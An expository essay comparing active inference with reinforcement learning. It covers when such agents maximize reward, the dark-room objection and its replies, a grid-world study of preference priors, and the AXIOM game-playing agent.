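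The preference for variety affects the agent's choices less as β grows. The gamble's entropy of 0.69 is worth 0.69/β units of reward, so at β = 1 the agent would turn down any sure reward below 1.69 to gamble. At β = 10 the threshold is 1.07, and at β = 100 it is 1.007. If the two options have exactly the same expected reward, the agent still gambles at every value of β.

### When active inference maximizes reward

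Da Costa and colleagues ask when an active inference agent is Bellman optimal, meaning that no other way of choosing actions would earn more expected reward from any state at any time. They assume a finite number of states and time steps, and an agent that already knows the reward function and the probability of each transition. They set the agent's preferences with the conversion formula and let β grow toward infinity.

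In that limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie and the agent observes states directly, it picks the one whose future states have the highest entropy. The authors describe this as keeping its options open.

The theorem considers the best plan at each finite β as β grows, because an infinite β would give every outcome except the best a preferred probability of zero. Neither plan in the table guarantees a reward of 2, so both would then have infinite risk and the agent could not compare them. How large β must be depends on how much the plans differ in reward and entropy. If one plan yields 0.01 more reward but the other has 0.69 more entropy, β must exceed 69 before the agent chooses the higher-reward plan.

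Finding the best fixed sequence of actions is not enough to act optimally, because a good agent adapts to what happens along the way. Da Costa and colleagues prove that the standard scheme, which scores whole sequences, is Bellman optimal when the agent plans one step ahead, but not when it plans further.

For example, suppose a left-hand door leads at random to room A or room B, each with two buttons. In room A the first button gives a reward of 2 and the second gives nothing, and in room B the rewards are swapped. A right-hand door leads to a certain reward of 1.5. An agent that goes left can see which room it is in and press the correct button to get 2. But the standard scheme scores fixed sequences such as "left, then first button", which gives 2 only half the time and so has an expected reward of 1. With a large β, the agent therefore goes right and gets only 1.5.

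A newer scheme called sophisticated inference avoids this mistake. It scores each action assuming that the agent will choose well in whatever state comes next, so it works out what to do in room A and in room B before it scores the left-hand door. In the limit of large β, this is the same as backward induction, which starts from the last decision and works back to the first. Da Costa and colleagues prove that sophisticated inference is Bellman optimal over any finite number of steps.

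The results also hold for agents that must infer hidden states, if the inference is exact. The published version of sophisticated inference generally approximates to save computation, so the reward it collects depends on the accuracy of the approximation. The proofs therefore show that active inference can reproduce reward maximization when a designer writes a reward into the prior, makes β very large and uses the right planning scheme. They do not cover an ordinary agent with a moderate β and the standard scheme.

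### Control as inference

Reinforcement learning researchers arrived at a similar construction by starting from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews a method that treats choosing actions as inference. The designer adds a yes-or-no variable to the model for each time step, where "yes" means the step was optimal. The probability of "yes" is exp(reward), after shifting the rewards so that none is above zero. The agent then assumes every step was optimal and infers which actions it must have taken.

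If actions have predictable results, this procedure maximizes expected reward plus the entropy of the agent's choices, which is the objective of maximum entropy reinforcement learning. Dividing the rewards by a temperature changes the relative weight of the two terms, and as the temperature approaches zero, the agent approaches an ordinary reward maximizer. The inverse of the temperature therefore has the same role as β.

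The agent assumes that things went well, which causes trouble when outcomes depend on chance, because it also infers that its luck was good. It values an uncertain outcome at the logarithm of the average of exp(reward), which comes to 1.43 for the even gamble between 0 and 2, compared with 1 for the sure reward. If losing gave a reward of −1,000 instead of 0, the value would fall only to 1.31, and the agent would still gamble. An active inference agent would refuse this second gamble because its prior gives a reward of −1,000 almost no probability, which makes the risk about 500. Both agents take the original gamble, but the first does so because it is optimistic and the active inference agent because it wants varied outcomes.

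Levine removes the optimism by fixing the model of the environment during inference, so that assuming success can change the agent's beliefs about its own actions but not about how chance events turn out. The agent then values both original options at 1, and its remaining preference for variety applies only to its own actions.

Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, trace the difference between the two frameworks to where the goal enters the model. Active inference puts it in the prior over observations, while control as inference puts it in a separate optimality variable. To test this, they wrote a variant of active inference with the goal in the likelihood. The information-gain term disappeared, and the objective became the one that control as inference uses when the agent can observe states directly. *Active Inference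 or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives an equivalent of active inference from inference-based optimal control with partial observations.

### A common framework

Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, describe all these agents with one formula. An agent's behavior produces an actual distribution over what happens, and the agent changes its behavior to reduce the KL divergence from that distribution to a target. Different targets give different kinds of agent:

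| Target proportional to | What the agent maximizes |
|---|---|
| exp(reward) | Expected reward plus the entropy of observations |
| exp(reward) × the distribution that the agent's own behavior produces | Expected reward |
| exp(reward) × the environment's dynamics × a uniform prior over actions | Expected reward plus the entropy of actions |

The first row describes the agent that gambles, and the third describes control as inference with Levine's correction. The second row describes ordinary reward maximization, which fits the framework only if the target changes whenever the agent's behavior does, so a designer could not write the target down in advance.

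Hafner and colleagues argue that a distribution is a more general way to specify a goal than a reward, since every system has a distribution over its states but not every system has a utility function for which it is optimal. They acknowledge, however, that the framework can describe any system that has reached a steady state if we take the system's actual distribution as the target. Such a description would fit even a stone at the bottom of a well, and it doesn't help a designer choose what an agent should do.

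Hafner and colleagues also disagree with Da Costa and colleagues about what active inference does, although Friston and Thomas Parr co-wrote both papers. Hafner and colleagues write expected free energy without the entropy of observations. With this formula, an agent with nothing left to learn seeks the single most probable observation under its preference prior instead of matching the whole distribution. Both plans in the gamble would score 1.41, so the agent would be indifferent. Predicting whether an active inference agent will gamble therefore requires knowing which formula its software computes.

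### Mistakes that survive the conversion

When a designer converts a reward function into a preference prior, any mistake in the reward function carries over. The building controller's reward ignored air quality, so a prior converted from it would give a stuffy room and a fresh room at 22 °C the same preferred probability.

The conversion can also add a preference that wasn't in the reward. A reward maximizer with this goal doesn't care about carbon dioxide. But if an active inference agent's model includes four possible carbon dioxide levels, their equal rewards become equal preferred probabilities, which the agent matches best when the level is unpredictable. Spreading the forecast evenly over the four levels, rather than predicting one, lowers the risk by ln 4, or 1.39. At β = 1, the agent would let the room's temperature drift up to about 1.2 degrees from the target to get that reduction.

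A preference prior also sets how much the goal counts relative to variety and information, which a reward function leaves unspecified. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change a reward maximizer's best behavior. In active inference, the same change multiplies β by ten, so variety and information count for a tenth as much relative to the goal.

### Whether the value of information is the real difference

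Supporters of active inference can accept the conversion but argue that it overlooks what sets the framework apart, which is that the agent values information without anyone having to add a reason for it. Da Costa and colleagues write that directed exploration "emerges naturally" from expected free energy, whereas reinforcement learners either act at random some of the time or receive "ad-hoc" information bonuses. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* likewise argues that reinforcement learning has no intrinsic mechanism for exploration because it optimizes for reward.

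Critics reply that adding a bonus is easy and routine in reinforcement learning. Da Costa and colleagues themselves list several methods, including curiosity rewards and Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were true. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) relates Thompson sampling to K-learning, a modification of control as inference that handles the agent's uncertainty in a more principled way. The "ad-hoc" criticism is also weaker if, as Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley argued, the information term in expected free energy is built into its definition.

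A deeper reply is that a reinforcement learner needs no bonus if it plans well enough. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) compares active inference with the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximizes expected reward while accounting for everything the agent might observe later. Such a policy already gives up immediate reward for information when that information can lead to enough reward later. Wei measures the value of information as the difference between what this policy earns and what an agent earns by planning as though future observations will never change its beliefs. In the two-door example, the Bayes-optimal agent goes left and earns 2, while the limited planner goes right and earns 1.5, so the information is worth 0.5.

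Standard active inference uses the second, more limited kind of planning and adds a bonus for expected information. Wei, who works at VERSES, proves a bound showing that this bonus helps close the gap in reward between the limited planner and the Bayes-optimal one. On this analysis, the bonus approximates something that an ideal reinforcement learner has without it.

The doors show where the approximation works and where it fails. When an agent can observe every state directly, the information term equals the entropy of its forecast, so entering a random room adds a bonus of 0.69. At β = 1, this bonus makes the agent prefer the left-hand door to the sure 1.5, and it goes left, sees the room and collects 2. If every button in both rooms instead gives a reward of 1, knowing the room is useless, but the bonus is still 0.69. The agent still goes left and gets 1 instead of 1.5. Raising β to 10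 makes the agent go right in both cases, which is the better choice in the second but not in the first.

A Bayes-optimal agent goes left only when the information is useful. Wei warns more generally that the information term can leave an agent "distracted" from collecting task rewards. The advantage of expected free energy is that it requires much less computation than planning for every possible observation, which is infeasible in most realistic problems.

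Wei's analysis also shows that the complete score, including the information term, can be written as a reward that depends on the agent's beliefs instead of on states of the world. A reward for particular forecasts can explain why the agent prefers a lottery to a sure 2, which no reward for the outcomes 0, 1 and 2 can explain. If such rewards are allowed, an active inference agent is a reinforcement learner with an unusual reward function and a limited method of planning.

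There is less evidence on how much the difference matters in practice. Da Costa and colleagues cite a 2021 simulation study by Sajid and colleagues, in which an active inference agent and a Bayesian reinforcement learner using Thompson sampling behaved similarly when the preferences concerned outcomes. When the researchers removed the reward signal, both agents chose policies that maximized some form of information gain. Da Costa and colleagues write that the theoretical and practical differences between the various approaches to exploration are still "largely unexplored".

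## The dark-room argument and the replies to it

The value of information also matters to the oldest objection to prediction-driven agents, the dark-room problem. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent acts only to minimize surprise.
2. Nothing is less surprising than a dark, silent room where nothing changes.
3. The agent should therefore find such a room and stay there.
4. People and other animals don't do this, and any that did would starve.
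5. So people and other animals do not act only to minimize surprise.

The argument's conclusion is about biology, but step 3 already gives a designer reason to worry, because an agent that looks for a dark room to stay in is useless.

Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, traces the idea to a 1992 paper by the mathematician David Mumford, who wrote that the cortex in some sense strives for perfect prediction and compared that state to Nirvana. Mumford meant this as an observation, but by 2009 it had become a common complaint about Friston's theory. The mountain-car paper, as quoted on the LessWrong page *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy*, reports that friends and colleagues invariably replied that they should then close their eyes or head for a dark room.

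### A dark room surprises an agent that expects light

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) wrote *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* as a conversation about their disagreement. Christopher Thornton, who works in informatics, presses the objection, Friston answers it, and the philosopher Andy Clark questions both.

Thornton points out that surprise depends on how an agent interprets what it senses. Someone who comes to watch football and finds the players running around the edge of the pitch will no longer be surprised if they decide that this is an athletics meeting. Thornton argues that if the theory lets agents adopt any interpretation, "agents reduce surprise" is true by definition. If it allows no interpretation, and probabilities are just the frequencies of raw sensory data, the claim is no longer true by definition, but it implies that every agent will go to the dark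 room.

Friston rejects step 2 of the argument. The entropy of the sensory input, H(s), is lowest in a dark room, but an agent minimizes its average surprise given its model, H(s | m), which depends on the probabilities the model assigns to inputs. Suppose one agent's model assigns darkness a probability of 0.99 at every moment and another's assigns it 0.02. The entropy of the dark room's input is zero for both agents, but each dark moment has a surprise of −ln 0.99 = 0.01 for the first and −ln 0.02 = 3.9 for the second.

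Suppose the second agent's model divides the remaining 0.98 of probability equally among seven lit scenes. Each scene then has a probability of 0.14 and a surprise of 1.97, so the agent halves its surprise by walking out of the dark room. It could then stare at the first lit scene forever, because seeing it again is no more surprising than seeing a new one. To keep the agent moving, its model has to make change probable, for example by giving a probability of only 0.02 to seeing the same scene twice in a row. Friston holds that animals have models like this. Because they evolved in a changing world, he argues, their models must "embody itinerant wandering through sensory states".

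Friston accepts that some agents belong in the dark, and gives cave-dwelling animals as an example. He says dark-room agents "can only exist if they can exist", and calls the tautology deliberate. He compares it to the one in natural selection, where animals exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist.

Thornton replies with four imaginary robots that film football matches. All four minimize surprise, but they assign probabilities differently. A blob of pink pixels appears in the corner of the picture. MIN1 judges colors by how light falls on solid objects. It finds pink somewhat unlikely and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. MIN2 judges the picture by the picture's own statistics, finds it unremarkable and does nothing. MIN3 expects every patch to have texture, so it roams the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. MIN4, which understands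 the world roughly as people do, recognizes the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

Friston answers that only one of the possible robots has the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a robot designer would select that one. Clark objects that somebody must first decide what job the robots should do and over what period to take the average, and that the theory determines neither. Friston replies that their only job is to minimize free energy over time.

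That reply doesn't help anyone who wants a match filmed. As Thornton describes the scene, MIN2 is the least surprised robot, and it films whatever is in front of it. A designer who wants good footage has to judge the robots by what they film.

### From one puzzle to several

Later writers found that Friston's answer settles only part of the problem. Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, divides it into three. The "negative problem" is why a surprise minimizer would not shut out all stimulation, and Sims thinks the reference to a model answers this. The "positive problem" is how such an agent could play, explore or seize an opportunity. The "triviality problem" is whether a theory still has empirical content if it can explain any behavior by assigning the agent suitable expectations.

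Sims illustrates the positive problem with examples from Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw. A wolf that acts on what it has come to expect should eat only its usual amount when deer suddenly become plentiful, and a woman who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket. Sims suggests that a deeper expectation of having food and resources outweighs her expectation of staying poor. This explains why she would accept the ticket, but only by adding an expectation that favors what most people would call her interests.

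Klein is less satisfied, arguing in *What do predictive coders want?* that solutions within predictive coding, the theory that the brain compares predictions with incoming signals and passes on the errors, either fit the evidence badly or require infeasible amounts of computation. The free energy principle might escape the problem, but only as a highly idealized model that is literally false. Sims reports that Klein compares it to a frictionless plane, which can be useful in physics even though none exists.

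In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) studied the paradox with a simulated agent. They blamed it mainly on a legacy of cognitivism, the traditional view of the mind as a computer, which holds that an agent should have an accurate model of the world. An agent with an accurate model would predict darkness in a dark room and have no error to correct. By contrast, Buckley's earlier temperature-seeking agent moved only because its model contained a false law.

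Their diagnosis explains how a model can drive action, but infinitely many inaccurate models are possible, and most of them would produce useless behavior. Someone or something therefore still has to choose which inaccurate model the agent uses.

### The exchange of 2020

In *The Dark Room Problem*, the psychologists Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the objection against predictive processing, the family of theories in which the mind's basic aim is to minimize prediction error. They grant that an agent would leave a dark room if it predicted that it doesn't linger in such places, but they object that this kind of explanation could explain any behavior. One could say that people dance because they predict they won't stay still, and that they give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds.

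Sun and Firestone compare this to a dispute over behaviorism in the 1950s. B. F. Skinner explained behavior by reinforcement, and Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves and make music alone, with nobody to reward them. Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that reinforcement then explained nothing, since any behavior could count as self-reinforcing.

Two groups replied in the same journal. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) argue that agents have optimistic predictions about their own future, such as adequate blood sugar during a famine, and act to make them true. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent that minimizes prediction error over the long run has to be curious now, because what it learns outside the room will improve its later predictions. A third reply, which Sims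 discusses and Sun and Firestone try to rebut, appeals to the body, since anyone who stays in a dark room eventually gets hungry.

All three replies give an agent a reason to leave the dark room. They differ in whether they also explain where its goal comes from and in how well that goal would persist as the agent keeps learning.

### Inborn expectations

*Controlled Optimism* relies on precision, the agent's confidence in a prediction. When precision is high, the agent acts to make the prediction true instead of revising it in response to contrary evidence. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that some predictions about the body's internal state have high precision from birth, while others acquire it through habit or from parents and peers. For example, a hunger striker's political conviction temporarily has higher precision than the expectation of being fed.

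The theory's defenders trace animals' inborn expectations to evolution. They treat natural selection as a slow form of learning, in which each generation updates the species' model of its surroundings. This explains where the expectations come from, but the explanation depends on which ancestors survived and reproduced. A machine has no such history, so its designer still has to supply the expectations. Van de Cruys and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that their theory makes specific predictions "once we define an organism and niche" and give the organism its initial expectations.

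Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, call the dark-room problem a "misapprehension" about the meaning of surprise. They say the expectations that make the room surprising can be innate, such as an aversion to dehydration, or learned from experience. The difference matters because further experience can remove a learned expectation.

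The agent whose model gives darkness a probability of 0.02 might have got that figure from a tally of 100 moments, 2 of them dark. If it is then locked in a dark room and keeps counting, after 100 more moments the probability of darkness is 102/200 = 0.51 and the surprise has fallen to 0.67. After 9,700 dark moments the probability reaches 0.99, and darkness surprises the agent as little as it would one built for the dark. If the original tally were 10,000 times larger, the same change would take 97 million moments.

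A firmer expectation therefore delays the loss but doesn't prevent it. An agent that can open the door will leave long before its tally changes much. The goal erodes when an agent fails to get what it expects, which is when a designer most needs the goal to hold.

The obvious remedy is to stop the agent from revising the expectation. Sims argues that if the brain merely represents an inborn expectation, nothing explains why prediction errors don't update it like any other. He suggests that the expectation may instead be part of the body's machinery. In cyanobacteria, for example, an internal clock with a cycle of about 24 hours works as the expectation. A buildup of phosphate at the wrong time of day works as the error signal and resets the clock, but the bacterium keeps its daily rhythm even without outside cues.

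Engineers can easily solve this difficulty in software by freezing part of the model, that is, excluding it from learning. But a frozen expectation causes another problem. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) reports an example from Klein's *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". If evidence can revise this prediction, a long thirst counts against it, and the agent may stop expecting to drink. If the prediction is frozen, the agent will keep drinking after it learns that the water is contaminated.

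Adding exceptions to the prediction doesn't help much. Sun and Firestone point out that people also go without water during religious fasts and hunger strikes, and nobody is born knowing about those. They argue that a prediction that listed every exception would merely describe what the person does.

Van de Cruys and colleagues present this flexibility as a strength of their theory. They describe a child who thinks of herself as a math whiz, discovers that she isn't very good at math, and revises the expectation, so what had worked as a goal becomes an ordinary belief. This is plausible as psychology, but in a machine, repeated failures could turn the designer's goal into an accurate forecast of failure. Some simulated agents go further and minimize surprise under a model they learn entirely from experience, so what they seek depends on what they have encountered.

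### Expected information gain

Seth and colleagues base their reply on the information term in expected free energy. The agent leaves the room because it expects to learn, even though leaving raises prediction error for a while.

Suppose an agent has no preferences among its observations, and a market stall outside the dark room has food on half of all days, at random. Looking at the stall gives the agent ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of information, while staying in the room gives it none. The agent therefore goes out every day to look at the stall, but has no reason to eat. If the stall always has food and the agent already knows this, looking provides no information, and the agent is indifferent between the stall and the room.

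Information gain can thus explain why an agent leaves the dark room, but it does not give the agent anything to do outside. The agent loses this motive once it has learned what it will find, unless the world keeps changing. Even then, the motive draws the agent to whatever is uncertain, whether or not that matters to anyone.

Sun and Firestone raise a related objection in their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020). People replay favorite songs and reread poems they know by heart, which teaches them very little. A terminally ill patient may take an exciting trip despite having no time left to use what it teaches. Sun and Firestone also note that Seth and colleagues never specify whether the long run is a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. An explanation with such a flexible time horizon could fit almost any behavior.

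A designer can set the horizon, like the six steps in EcoNet, but the origin of the information term remains a problem. Seth and colleagues write that such terms arise naturally from the mathematics instead of being "bolted on ad hoc". Yet three of the four, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, also wrote *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which offers an alternative formula, the free energy of the future. An agent using that formula would have no curiosity to make it leave the room. The reply works for agents that minimize expected free energy, but it does not show that every agent that minimizes surprise over the long run must be curious.

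Minimizing expected free energy does not guarantee that an agent will leave the dark room. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) considers making a learning agent, before it has any task, prefer the transitions that its world model treats as most certain. If the agent then minimized expected free energy in the usual way, it would stay in the region where it expected the least surprise. The designers call this result of the preferences a dark-room problem, and they avoid it by adjusting a scaling parameter so that the agent favors actions expected to improve its model.

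Some defenders attribute to expected free energy a solution that comes from inborn expectations. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) says that adding expected free energy "elegantly solves" the dark-room problem, but then explains that humans don't expect to spend long periods in dark rooms, although a bat might. Friston gave the same answer in 2012, and it would work equally well without an information term.

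### Hunger and other bodily needs

A person in a dark room may have nothing to see or hear, but still receives signals from their body. Sims describes how the brain might predict signals about heart rate, blood sugar and temperature as well as sights and sounds. As blood sugar falls below what the brain predicts, the prediction error grows and the person feels it as hunger, which eating removes. On this account, step 2 of the argument leaves out signals from inside the body.

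Sun and Firestone answer by quoting Klein, who writes that "predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it." Someone lying in the dark can predict exactly how hungry they will get and that they will then die.

The two sides use "predict" in different senses, which lead to different values for surprise. Suppose the agent's model correctly forecasts that a day without food leads to hunger with a probability of 0.95. When hunger arrives, its surprise is −ln 0.95 = 0.05, and the agent has almost no reason to move. Suppose instead that the model gives hunger a probability of 0.02 whatever the agent has eaten. Hunger then has a surprise of 3.9 at every moment, so the agent goes to look for food, even though this model is bad at forecasting hunger.

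So the appeal to the body depends on an expectation that the agent will be well fed, and it has the same weaknesses as other inborn expectations. A starving animal will probably die before it gets used to starving, so natural selection preserves the expectation. Selection doesn't do this for a robot with a low battery, so its designer has to specify that a low battery is improbable and then keep the robot from learning otherwise.

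Even a well-protected set of bodily expectations accounts for little of what people do. Sun and Firestone imagine a "Homeostatic Room", which adds a thermostat and an intravenous drip with the right electrolytes to the original dark room. Every bodily prediction comes true there, yet they doubt that anyone would stay. A household robot that expected only a full battery and a moderate temperature could satisfy both expectations by staying on its charger.

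In *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished comment on the exchange, Klein (2020) notes another weakness: an agent controlled by errors has to wait for an error and then test its way to a solution, which is too slow when a lion is approaching. He quotes the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who called control by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior". Planning agents partly avoid this problem because they can forecast hunger and act before it arrives, but only if they also have a separate preference against hunger.

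### Whether the expectations are desires

In their rejoinder, Sun and Firestone accuse the defenders of "smuggling in desires", because whether a prediction is optimistic depends on what a person wants. A feast is an optimistic prediction for most people, but an ascetic's might be a day of solitary meditation. A theory meant to replace desires with predictions would then need desires to choose the predictions. They add that appealing to evolution won't help, because the ascetic isn't following an evolved drive.

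They also point to predictions that people hope will turn out false. Someone going out for the evening expects to drink too much, so they bring less cash and ask friends to keep an eye on them. If predictions worked as goals, the expectation would lead them to drink too much. Likewise, people who expect the stock market to crash do not try to crash it.

Clark defends the opposite view in *Beyond desire?* (2020), that desires are webs of prior beliefs that shape behavior. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, develop a related answer, in which the predictive hierarchy gives some predictions priority over others. Junker and colleagues argue that such answers rely heavily on precision. If a person raises the precision of a prediction because they want it to come true, the explanation still depends on desire.

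Junker and colleagues resolve much of the dispute by separating two designs that both sides had treated as one. In "optimistic" predictive processing, a single set of predictions both describes the world and drives action. "Preference" predictive processing covers the planning agents, which keep their preferences in a separate table, C. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives in an entirely blue world. It learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. Because the agent uses C to choose actions and doesn't revise it along with its beliefs, they conclude that C works as a desire.

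Defenders can point out that the theory's textbooks call these preferences prior beliefs. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" in this literature means only a probability distribution. Whether a distribution works as a belief or as a desire depends on what the agent does with it.

The separate table of preferences also solves the problem of pessimistic predictions. A planner can predict that it will drink heavily if it brings plenty of cash, give that plan a bad score and leave the cash at home. According to Junker and colleagues, this separation means giving up the claim that predictions alone explain the mind. They warn that the separation must extend to learning, because an agent that revises its preferences by the same rule as its beliefs will come to prefer whatever it usually gets.

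The charge of smuggling is not a problem for an engineer building an agent, who needs somewhere to specify the goal and can call it a preference, a prior or a desire. But the charge does imply that an agent cannot get its goals from prediction alone.

### An unfinished specification or an empty theory

The instruction "minimize surprise" does not specify a goal until something fixes what the agent's model expects. Until then, an agent could be following it by sitting in the dark, looking for a tartan flag or running from an elephant. Defenders of the theory largely agree. In the dialogue with Thornton and Clark, Friston says that surprise "is only defined in relation to a model", and he uses this to dissolve the dark-room problem.

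A further objection is that the theory is empty. Seth and colleagues answer that the free energy principle is a framework for generating hypotheses, not a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. Sun and Firestone find this "a little too clever", because people can still ask which mental phenomena the framework helps to explain. They think the claim that it explains all of them is falsifiable, just as the claim that reinforcement explains all behavior was.

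Sims defends the principle by comparing it with natural selection, which also rests on something close to a definition and still supports a great deal of empirical work. Friston says one result of the principle is that adaptive agents must perform some kind of perceptual inference. Klein replies that this is undoubtedly true, but that hardly anyone since Leibniz has denied that adaptive action requires causal contact with the outside world.

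The emptiness objection is much weaker against a particular machine. Once a designer has specified an active inference agent's likelihood, transitions and preferences, and chosen a formula for scoring plans, anyone can calculate whether it will leave the dark room. In the same way, "maximize reward" leaves the goal open until someone writes the reward function, but a finished reinforcement learner has testable behavior.

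Nobody has written down the tables of expectations for people and animals, so researchers often have to infer the expectations from the behavior they are supposed to explain. This makes the comparison with Skinner hard to dismiss. The same difficulty arises when experimenters replace the feedback to living neurons in a dish with silence, because they cannot tell from the theory alone whether the culture expects silence.

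## Simulated agents whose preferences are set by the designer

The designer of a simulated agent writes its preferences and so knows exactly what they are. If the agent goes wrong, the designer can check whether the fault lies in the preferences, the forecasts or the scoring formula. Torresan and colleagues did this in a very small world, giving otherwise identical agents four different preference priors for reaching the same place.

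### Four ways to prefer one corner of a grid

The world is a three-by-three grid without obstacles. An agent starts in the top left cell and should reach the bottom right one. It always sees which cell it is in, but it has to learn where each of its four possible moves leads. The same move from the same cell always has the same result. An episode lasts five time steps, so the agent makes four moves and has 4⁴ = 256 possible policies. Only six of them reach the corner, each a different ordering of two moves right and two moves down.

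Half of the agents had hard goals, concentrated on one cell, and half had soft goals that favored cells nearer the target. Within each half, some agents had the final corner as their target at every time step, and others had a sequence of targets along a route to that corner. The researchers trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes.

From the eighth episode on, every agent with hard, step-by-step goals reached the corner every time. Agents with soft, step-by-step goals took longer to learn, and some still missed the corner in several later episodes. An agent can be in only one cell at a time, so in this predictable world no policy could match a preference spread over several cells. The risk of every policy settled between 2 and 4, and risk did not clearly distinguish successful policies from unsuccessful ones.

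Agents that had only the final goal were less reliable. Their success rate dropped sharply around episode 50 and then recovered. For the rest of the experiment, at least 60 percent of them reached the corner in most episodes. Over all 200 episodes, the soft-goal agents spent 15 percent of their time steps in the corner and the hard-goal agents spent 14.2 percent. The maximum possible was 20 percent, because the corner is four moves from the start.

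The agents with only the final goal learned more about their world. They discovered all six routes, while the agents with step-by-step goals settled on one route and learned little about moves off it. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the agents with only the final goal might cope better if a route were blocked, but they did not test this.

### When an unknown outcome beats a known route

The agents with only the final goal sometimes rated policies that missed the corner above the six that reached it. Torresan and colleagues trace this to the risk term, which measures how far the forecast is from the preference. An agent that has rarely tried a policy doesn't know where it leads, so its forecast is spread over many cells. When the preference is sharp, a spread-out forecast has lower risk than a confident forecast of the wrong cell.

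Suppose the preference prior gives the goal cell a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight cells 0.01. The risk at a single time step is then:

| Forecast | Risk |
|---|---|
| Certainly the goal cell | 0.08 |
| Any of the nine cells, with equal probability | 1.9 |
| Certainly one of the other cells | 4.6 |

A move that the agent is certain will end in the goal cell still has the lowest risk. But the agent adds up the risk of all four moves, and even on the best route the first three end outside the goal cell. A known route to the corner therefore scores 3 × 4.6 + 0.08 = 13.9. A policy about which the agent knows nothing scores 4 × 1.9 = 7.6, so the agent ranks it above a route that it knows to be correct. A policy that is certain to miss at every step scores 18.4. Complete ignorance is an extreme case, since the agents soon learn where a first move leads, but partial ignorance shifts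 the scores in the same direction.

The error comes from the same preference for variety that made the agent gamble in the earlier example with three rewards. Risk subtracts the forecast's entropy, which is 2.2 for a uniform guess over nine cells. Without that subtraction, the guess would score 4.1 per step and 16.4 in total, and the agent would choose the known route. The formula subtracts the same entropy whether a forecast is spread out because the world is random or because the agent hasn't learned what happens.

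Torresan and colleagues recommend softer preferences as a remedy, but their evidence is thin. The soft-goal agents spent slightly more time in the corner overall, but their drop around episode 50 was deeper. A simple calculation doesn't support the remedy either. If the preferred probability falls by a factor of 2.7 with each extra move from the goal, the known route scores 9.3 and the complete guess 2.5, a slightly wider gap than before. A sharper preference would correct the ranking, but only if each other cell's probability fell below about one in seven million. Hard, step-by-step goals work much better, because an agent on the prescribed route hits its target at every step and scores only 0.33.

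The agents' method of choosing actions limited the damage. They picked each move by its total probability across all policies. All six successful policies begin with a move right or down, and their combined probability usually outweighed that of the most probable policy when that policy was misleading. Vague forecasts also raised the variational free energy of unfamiliar policies, making those policies less probable.

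Trying a bad policy also helped, because the agent learned where it led and stopped assigning it a low risk. In some agents, the probabilities of the failing policies declined from about episode 160. Torresan and colleagues describe this effect as an implicit drive to explore. It did little harm in a grid where a mistake wasted only one episode and a single try revealed what a move does. Learning this way could do much more harm where a single try can cause lasting damage or where outcomes vary.

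In episode 50, these agents missed the corner because of how the formula treated their ignorance, even though the designers had written the correct goal. An observer could have mistaken this for a wrong goal, so the designer of such an agent can't judge a preference prior from behavior alone, at least until the agent has learned what its actions do.

### Reward as a preferred observation

An agent that plans 20 moves ahead in the same grid would have to score about a trillion policies, and a video game has far too many possible screens for anyone to assign each one a probability. Researchers who work on larger problems therefore usually start from a benchmark that already supplies a reward. Torresan and colleagues explain that this requires only a small change to the formal setup, which is to make each observation a pair of what the agent would ordinarily see and the reward. The designer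 then specifies that the agent prefers observations with high rewards.

When an agent's preferences are taken from a benchmark's reward, whoever built the benchmark has set the goal, including any hints along the way. As Torresan and colleagues point out, a reward that rises as the agent gets closer acts as a soft preference, and a reward for intermediate achievements acts as a set of step-by-step goals. Using the benchmark's reward allows a fair comparison with reinforcement learners, since both kinds of agent pursue the same score. But the comparison can't show whether a probability distribution is a better way to express what a designer wants.

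*AXIOM* (2025), from VERSES, describes one of the strongest systems built this way, an agent that learns to play simple video games from the pixels on the screen. It divides the picture into objects, sorts them into types and learns a small set of motions, such as falling or bouncing. Another part of the model learns which encounters between objects change their motion or the score. Reward is one of the variables this part predicts, so the agent has to discover which events earn points.

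The goal term in the paper's main equation is labeled "utility" and written as the log probability of reward. The planning procedure in the appendix uses predicted rewards directly. It simulates up to 512 plans of 32 steps and scores each by summing the predicted rewards, with a small discount for later ones, and adding 0.1 times the expected information gain. A reinforcement learner with a curiosity bonus could use the same score, and the researchers set the weight of 0.1 themselves.

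AXIOM played ten games, with ten runs of 10,000 steps per game. The baselines were BBF, which learns the value of actions without modeling the game, and DreamerV3, which learns a model and trains a policy inside it. AXIOM had the highest average score in six games, sometimes by a wide margin. In Hunt, for example, it scored 206, compared with 4 for BBF and 6 for DreamerV3. It tied with the better baseline in two more games. It scored below both in Cross (−68, against −48 and −27) and Drive (−49, against −37 and −45), although the text of *AXIOM* describes the agent's scores as higher or on par in every game.

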